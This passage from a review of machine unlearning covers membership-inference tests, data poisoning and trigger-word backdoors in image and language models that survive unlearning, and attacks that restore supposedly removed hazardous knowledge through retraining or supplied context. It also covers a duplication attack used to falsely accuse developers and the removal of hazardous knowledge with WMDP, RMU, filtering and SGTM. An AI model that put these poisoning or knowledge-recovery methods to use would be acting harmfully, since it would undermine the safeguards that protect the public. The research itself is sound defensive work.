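Here *s* is the new model's score for the image, which is its rescaled confidence in the correct label. The two functions give the heights of the bell curves at *s*. If unlearning were perfect, the curves would coincide and *p* would always be one half.

Before any unlearning, this test and a standard one were both right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two best methods, the standard test was right less than 55% of the time. One of these methods, SCRUB, trains the model to move away from its old predictions on the forget set and stay close to them on the retain set. The other pushes many weights towards zero while fine-tuning on the retain set. With its individual rules, this test had an advantage over guessing two to three times as large as the standard test's. The two tests ranked the methods similarly, so a test that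 needs less computation may be good enough for choosing between methods even though it underestimates the leak.

For every method, some forgotten images became easier to identify after unlearning than before. With NegGrad+, which raises the error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, nearly 70% of the retained images also became easier to identify. Fine-tuning on the retain set probably contributes, because it makes the model fit those images more closely.

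Unlearning for longer doesn't solve the problem. When Hayes and colleagues removed random strings of characters from a fine-tuned language model, the strings were hardest to detect after two passes. By the tenth pass, the attack worked as well as it had before unlearning, because the model's error on those strings had become large enough to distinguish them from unseen ones. The researchers then tried stopping the unlearning of each string once its score reached the level of an unseen one. The attack was still right more than 75% of the time, because unlearning the remaining strings kept changing the scores of the finished ones.

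These tests assume an attacker who knows the training method and can train many similar models. Hayes and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic in most settings, but argue that a privacy test should come as close as possible to the strongest attack. A developer checking a method already has the necessary access.

The choice of which records to delete also matters. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, noted that nearly all evaluations delete random records, most of which a model barely memorises. They selected 600 CIFAR-10 images that models memorise strongly and 600 that they memorise weakly, and unlearned images of both kinds together. Their attacker sees only the unlearned model. The table gives the share of deleted images that the attack identified while wrongly flagging 1% of images never used in training.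 Random guessing would identify 1%.

| Unlearning method | Random images | Strongly memorised images |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 7% | 22.75% |
| NegGrad+ | 4% | 18.48% |
| SCRUB | 3% | 8.53% |
| Pushing weights towards zero | 1% | 1.9% |

The researchers suspect that batching is the cause. Most of these methods average the gradients of several images at each step, and a step large enough for the weakly memorised images may be too small for the others. The figures come from a single run of each method, but ten further runs with SCRUB gave a similar average of 11.8%. In those runs, the selection of images mattered more than the attack. When Naderloui and colleagues applied their own version of Hayes and colleagues' test to the strongly memorised images, its success against SCRUB rose from 1.13% to 8.6%. Changing only the attack raised it to 1.7%.

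The method in the last row hides deleted images well, but it does not imitate retraining. A second test distinguished its results from those of a retrained model with 81.1% accuracy. The method also reduced accuracy on images that were meant to be kept. A retrained model correctly classified 96.19% of the strongly memorised images in the retain set, while the model with many near-zero weights correctly classified only 45.10%. Some of the method's apparent privacy may therefore come from forgetting unusual images in general.

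### Influence that survives deletion

Cao and Yang wanted unlearning to repair systems that attackers had corrupted, and subtracting the polluted records fully restored their malware detector. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested whether approximate methods can do the same for neural networks in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024). They poisoned part of the training data of image classifiers and language models, then gave eight unlearning methods all the poisoned records as the forget set.

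Some of the poison made a model misclassify one chosen image, or respond wrongly whenever a text contained a trigger word such as "Disney". Other poison lowered accuracy on all inputs. The researchers also devised a harmless kind as a measuring tool. They added random noise ξ to a training image, kept a copy of the noise, and later checked whether the model still depended on it:

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖)

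Here *g* shows how the model's error changes as each pixel of the clean image changes, and ε is the scale of the noise. The angle brackets measure how closely *g* and ξ point in the same direction. If the model has no trace of the noise, *I* averages about zero over many images. Training on the noisy images raises the average, and successful unlearning should bring it back down. This check needs only one training run, whereas the tests with individual rules need hundreds of models.

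None of the eight methods removed the effects of every kind of poison, even with a relatively large computing budget. Success varied with the attack and the task, and Pawelczyk and colleagues concluded that the methods currently offer little benefit over retraining. *Position* (2026) explains that poison is a revealing test because an attacker designs it to change behaviour indirectly. A model can therefore stop reproducing the poisoned records and still show the behaviour it learned from them.

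*MUBox* (2025) also found that results vary with the type of attack. When the attacker had mislabelled thousands of CIFAR-10 images, the method that pushes weights towards zero best balanced removing the damage and keeping the model useful. An operator who knows the type of attack might therefore find a suitable method, but operators seldom know the type in advance.

Operators seldom have a complete list of the poisoned records. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining then fails too, because the undiscovered poison goes back into the new model. Their method edits the trained model to remove the trigger, using only the poison that the operator has found. It lost 1.41% accuracy on average, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. Imitating retraining is the wrong goal here, because the operator wants to remove the influence of records that are still in the retain set.

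Attackers can exploit the same weakness. In *Data Duplication*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker who copies part of a training set, slips the copies into it and later asks the developer to unlearn them. The developer retrains without the copies, but the originals remain in the training set. A test for the deleted data then suggests that it is still in the model, so the attacker can accuse an honest developer of lying.

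Removing duplicates before training can miss near-copies. To evade this step, Ye and colleagues trained a network to produce images that look different from the originals but have nearly the same features (the patterns a classifier extracts), and some of these images escaped detection. The researchers describe the result as a failure, under certain conditions, of the "gold standard", retraining from scratch. Retraining still meets its definition, which concerns particular records, but it is not enough for a person who wants a model to forget a fact about them that also appears in other people's records.

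### Checking a deletion from outside

A user who requests deletion usually has to trust that the provider carried it out. Inspecting the model's new parameters wouldn't prove it, because different data sets can produce the same parameters. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) examined this problem. For example, a model that stores only the average of its data will store 4 whether it is trained on 2, 4 and 6 or on just 2 and 6. A provider asked to delete the record 4 could leave the model unchanged and truthfully say that it matches a retrained one.

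Thudi and colleagues applied this argument to neural networks and concluded that closeness to a retrained model can't define approximate unlearning, because a provider could meet that standard without changing anything. They also concluded that the only claim an auditor can check is that the provider ran a particular algorithm, and that the algorithm has to allow for such an audit. Tests on the finished model can still expose a failed deletion, but passing them doesn't prove that the data was deleted.

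*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) notes that outsiders generally can't audit the comparison with retraining, and replaces it with a statistical test of whether the model's outputs are independent of the information to be forgotten. It proves that a model that meets this criterion and remains useful also satisfies a form of approximate unlearning. The test may suit a user who cares about what the model reveals, but it doesn't show what the provider did with the data.

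*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) instead describes how a provider can prove that it carried out the unlearning procedure. It uses SNARKs, short cryptographic proofs that a computer did a calculation correctly, which others can check without repeating the calculation. The provider commits to the model, its training data, the unlearned data and the current state of the system by publishing hashes, digital fingerprints that change if the underlying data changes. It then proves that it trained the model correctly on the committed data and, after a request, that it performed the unlearning correctly. Users can check the proofs against the commitments.

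Such a proof covers only the data and the model in the commitment, so it can't rule out that the provider has kept another copy of the record or trained a second model on it. A near-copy of the record has a different hash, so it could remain in the training data unnoticed. The proof also doesn't prevent the leak that Chen and colleagues found, because a correctly unlearned model still differs from its predecessor.

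### What regulators ask of trained models

European regulators have concentrated on what someone could extract from a model. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board said that developers can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. They must show that the likelihood of extracting personal data from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant for any person whose data they used. The Board listed resistance to membership inference and reconstruction attacks among the relevant evidence. The standard applies to each person, so a good average result on a forget set would not be enough. If a developer processed the data unlawfully, authorities can order it to erase part of the data set or, where that is not possible, the whole data set or the model.

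## Removing hazardous knowledge from language models (2024–2026)

Cao and Yang's method and SISA both start from a list of records to delete. Since about 2024, safety researchers have tried instead to use unlearning to rid language models of hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons. Nobody can list all the records behind it, because a model acquires it from many papers, textbooks and web pages, most of them harmless on their own.

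### From records to abilities

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) compare removal tasks by how easily a developer can trace the target to particular training data. One person's record is the easiest to trace. Knowledge spread over many documents is harder, and an ability is hardest because it comes from combining many pieces of knowledge. For instance, a model that has unlearned security exploits might reconstruct them from basic programming concepts. Barez and colleagues therefore consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning.

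Retraining from scratch is a weaker standard for removing knowledge than for removing specific records. It guarantees that the excluded records had no influence on the model, but someone has to choose which records to exclude. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, illustrate the difficulty with Spider-Man. If a developer deletes every copyrighted picture of the character, photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes may remain. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would remove far more than intended.

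Even a careful choice of training records may not keep hazardous knowledge out of a model. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, asked an image generator for the cartoon character SpongeBob. It drew him, although its developers had trained it on openly licensed pictures that did not include him. Similarly, a language model could meet the definition of exact unlearning and still answer a dangerous question.

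### The WMDP questions

Before 2024, developers tested models for hazardous knowledge mostly in private, so outside researchers had no common measure of whether unlearning worked. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public one, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Academics and technical consultants wrote its 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions at a cost of more than $200,000. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which still uses the benchmark to test unlearning, counts about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

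A public list of dangerous questions would help attackers. The WMDP questions therefore test knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as an earlier step towards it or one component of it. At least two experts checked each question. They judged 122 of the biology questions too sensitive to publish, and Li and colleagues compared one model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the public ones. The results were similar before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute for the sensitive ones.

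A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan. Scores can also overstate knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

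### Misdirecting the model's activations

Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers called activations. RMU changes the activations at one layer by training the model to reduce the sum of two losses:

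L_forget = average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖², over the tokens t in the forget text

L_retain = average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖², over the tokens t in the retain text

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

Here M(t) is the activations for token *t* in the model being changed, and M₀(t) is the activations in the original model. The vector *u* is a fixed random direction, *c* sets how far along it the target lies, and α is the weight of the retain loss. Suppose each token has only two activations, *u* is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 10. The target is then (6, 8), and a token with activations (1, 2) adds 5² + 6² = 61 to the sum in the forget loss. Training moves the activations for all hazardous text towards this meaningless target, which is hard for later layers to process. The retain loss keeps the activations for other text close to their original values.

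Li and colleagues used the research papers behind the questions as the forget text for biology, and text from the code-sharing site GitHub for cybersecurity. The retain text came from Wikipedia. The forget text was only a sample of each subject, and they hoped that the unlearning would spread to the rest. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

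The table shows accuracy before and after RMU on three openly available models. MMLU is a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects. Random guessing scores 25% on all three tests.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

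Older methods did much worse. On Zephyr-7B, SCRUB lowered the biology score only to 43.8% and cut the score on a conversation test from 7.33 to 1.43, whereas RMU left it at 7.10. But RMU did some damage that the MMLU averages don't show. It preserved accuracy on college biology and computer science, but accuracy fell sharply on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the hazardous ones.

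Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the answers from the unlearned models' activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance, which Li and colleagues took as evidence that RMU does more than hide the knowledge. But they conceded that RMU, which alters only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Barez and colleagues cite a later finding that much of the effect comes from noise that the altered model adds when it detects hazardous text. RMU's low biology scores fit this explanation. A model that had lost only the facts could still use shortcuts such as picking answers by length, which scores 46% on the biology questions, but models altered with RMU scored well below that.

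*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that later tests recovered much of the knowledge these unlearning methods had supposedly removed. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) proposes a more durable method but does not present it as a complete solution.

### Removal and output suppression

Bogen and colleagues distinguish two goals that researchers often call by the same name. Removal eliminates the influence of chosen training data on a model's parameters. Output suppression makes unwanted answers less likely but may leave the knowledge in the parameters. Bogen and colleagues classify most unlearning methods for generative AI, including those that change parameters, as output suppression and consider them closer to ordinary safety training than to unlearning.

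The risk from hazardous knowledge left in a model's parameters depends on who controls them. Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for models that people can use only through the developer's own service. The developer can apply RMU just before making the model available and add other safeguards around it. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, so knowledge left in its parameters remains a risk. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their work does not solve this problem.

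Bogen and colleagues argue that output suppression would probably not satisfy a law that required a developer to remove a particular record. Exact methods might satisfy such a law, but a developer can't apply them to a finished model.

### Keeping the knowledge out

A developer can instead filter hazardous text out of the data before training. This amounts to retraining from scratch without the forget set, which here is the text the filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each.

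Their filter has two stages. The first flags any document containing at least two terms from a list that another language model had extracted from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. This stage left about 92% of the documents unflagged. A small classifier then labels each flagged document as one to keep or remove. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. In the stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the main training set.

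The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the WMDP biology questions, little more than it would have scored by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used harder versions of the test. In one, models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not fall. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards added after training could withstand.

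These results are some evidence against the argument that models can rebuild an ability from harmless facts. As far as the questions could show, the filtered models did not rebuild the missing biology from the rest of their training data. But these models were weak for their time, and a more capable one might infer more.

Filtering has other limits. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer with each question. Adding a method that, like RMU, disrupts activations on harmful text largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood every attack they tried. They also conceded that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms. Filtering seems to work for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text.

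Leading developers had begun to filter training data by 2025. O'Brien and colleagues list OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among those that had mentioned it publicly. None had explained exactly what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result, so outsiders could not compare their filters with the published experiments.

### Confining a subject to part of the model

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98% of hazardous documents, but at that setting only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A looser filter would keep more harmless text but also miss more hazardous text. The paper's method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), lets the model learn from all the text but steers knowledge of the unwanted subject into a small set of parameters that the developer later erases.

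In their main experiment, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They dedicated about 3% of the attention heads and 1.6% of the other hidden units in each layer to biology. Training then depended on an article's label:

- Articles labelled as biology passed through the whole network but updated only the dedicated parameters.
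- A tenth of the other articles passed through the network with the dedicated parameters set to zero, so the rest of the model learned to work without them.
- The remaining articles trained the whole network in the usual way, and some of them contained biology that the labels had missed.

After training, the researchers set the dedicated parameters to zero permanently.

The method tolerates labelling errors because unlabelled text on the unwanted subject tends to update the dedicated parameters too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing its Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the erasure, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so about 0.7% of the information had leaked. With filtering, a model learns in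 full from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

The researchers compared SGTM on Wikipedia with two filters, one that removed only biology articles and one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either filter and kept more knowledge of the related subjects than the stricter one. It needed 5–6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

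The researchers then retrained each model on biology and counted the steps it needed to match a model that had never had the subject removed. The model treated with RMU took 50 steps, while SGTM and the stricter filter both took 350. SGTM's advantage over filtering is therefore that it copes better with bad labels, not that it makes the knowledge harder to restore. Shilov and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. Their models were too small for the WMDP questions to give meaningful results, so they measured only how well the models predicted text. They also expect SGTM to be vulnerable, as filtering is, when a user supplies the missing information.

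Like SISA, SGTM confines what a model learns so that a developer can delete it later. SISA's constituent models are completely separate. Because SGTM's two sets of parameters work together in one network and unlabelled text updates both, a developer can measure leakage but can't rule it out. SISA can delete any record, but deleting a subject spread across every shard would take as much retraining as starting over. SGTM can erase a whole subject without retraining if the developer chose that subject before training began.

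### Controlling what the model produces

Alkhatib and colleagues argue in a position paper that researchers should stop using a retrained model as the standard for unlearning and instead set statistical limits on what a system produces. They make three objections to the old standard. First, small changes in parameters can greatly change behaviour. In five image classifiers, altering the weights by at most 2% lowered accuracy by 12% to 82%. Second, a provider can forge evidence of unlearning, as Thudi and colleagues showed. Third, a retrained model may still produce the unwanted output, as in the SpongeBob example.

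The first objection doesn't apply to exact unlearning, which gives the same distribution of outputs as retraining. The third is the most serious for hazardous knowledge, because it applies even when unlearning is perfect.

Their alternative sets two conditions:

P(the system gives an acceptable answer, on retained material) ≥ 1 − α

P(the system fails to give such an answer, on forgotten material) ≥ β

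The developer defines an acceptable answer by choosing a scoring rule and a threshold, then checks both conditions on a sample of test cases. For hazardous knowledge, an acceptable answer might be one that is correct and detailed. With α = 5% and β = 99%, the system would have to give acceptable answers to at least 95% of ordinary questions and fail to give them to at least 99% of hazardous ones. The developer may meet these conditions by changing parameters, filtering outputs or any other means.

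Alkhatib and colleagues base their argument mainly on privacy, copyright and abusive content, where a low average failure rate may be good enough. A low average rate is less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If each of 100 attempts has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The guarantee also assumes that real questions resemble the test cases. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail when people deliberately probe for forgotten material, though they expect statistical methods designed for changing conditions to help. They also concede that output limits may not satisfy data protection law, which governs how organisations use personal data as well as what their models reveal.

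Bogen and colleagues agree that retraining can't guarantee what a model will produce, but they doubt that controlling outputs can prevent misuse. A harmless-looking answer can serve a harmful purpose, and no technical method can account for everything a person might do with it. An output filter also has to detect what it blocks, so the knowledge may remain in the system even after a developer removes it from the main model.

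Barez and colleagues argue that both removal and output control can hinder defenders, who need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A model that has lost its detailed understanding of security flaws may miss them when checking code. Li and colleagues suggested giving the public an unlearned model and letting approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, use the original. SGTM could supply both versions from a single training run, since the full model exists until the developer erases the dedicated parameters. The developer would still have to verify who its customers are and what they intend to do.
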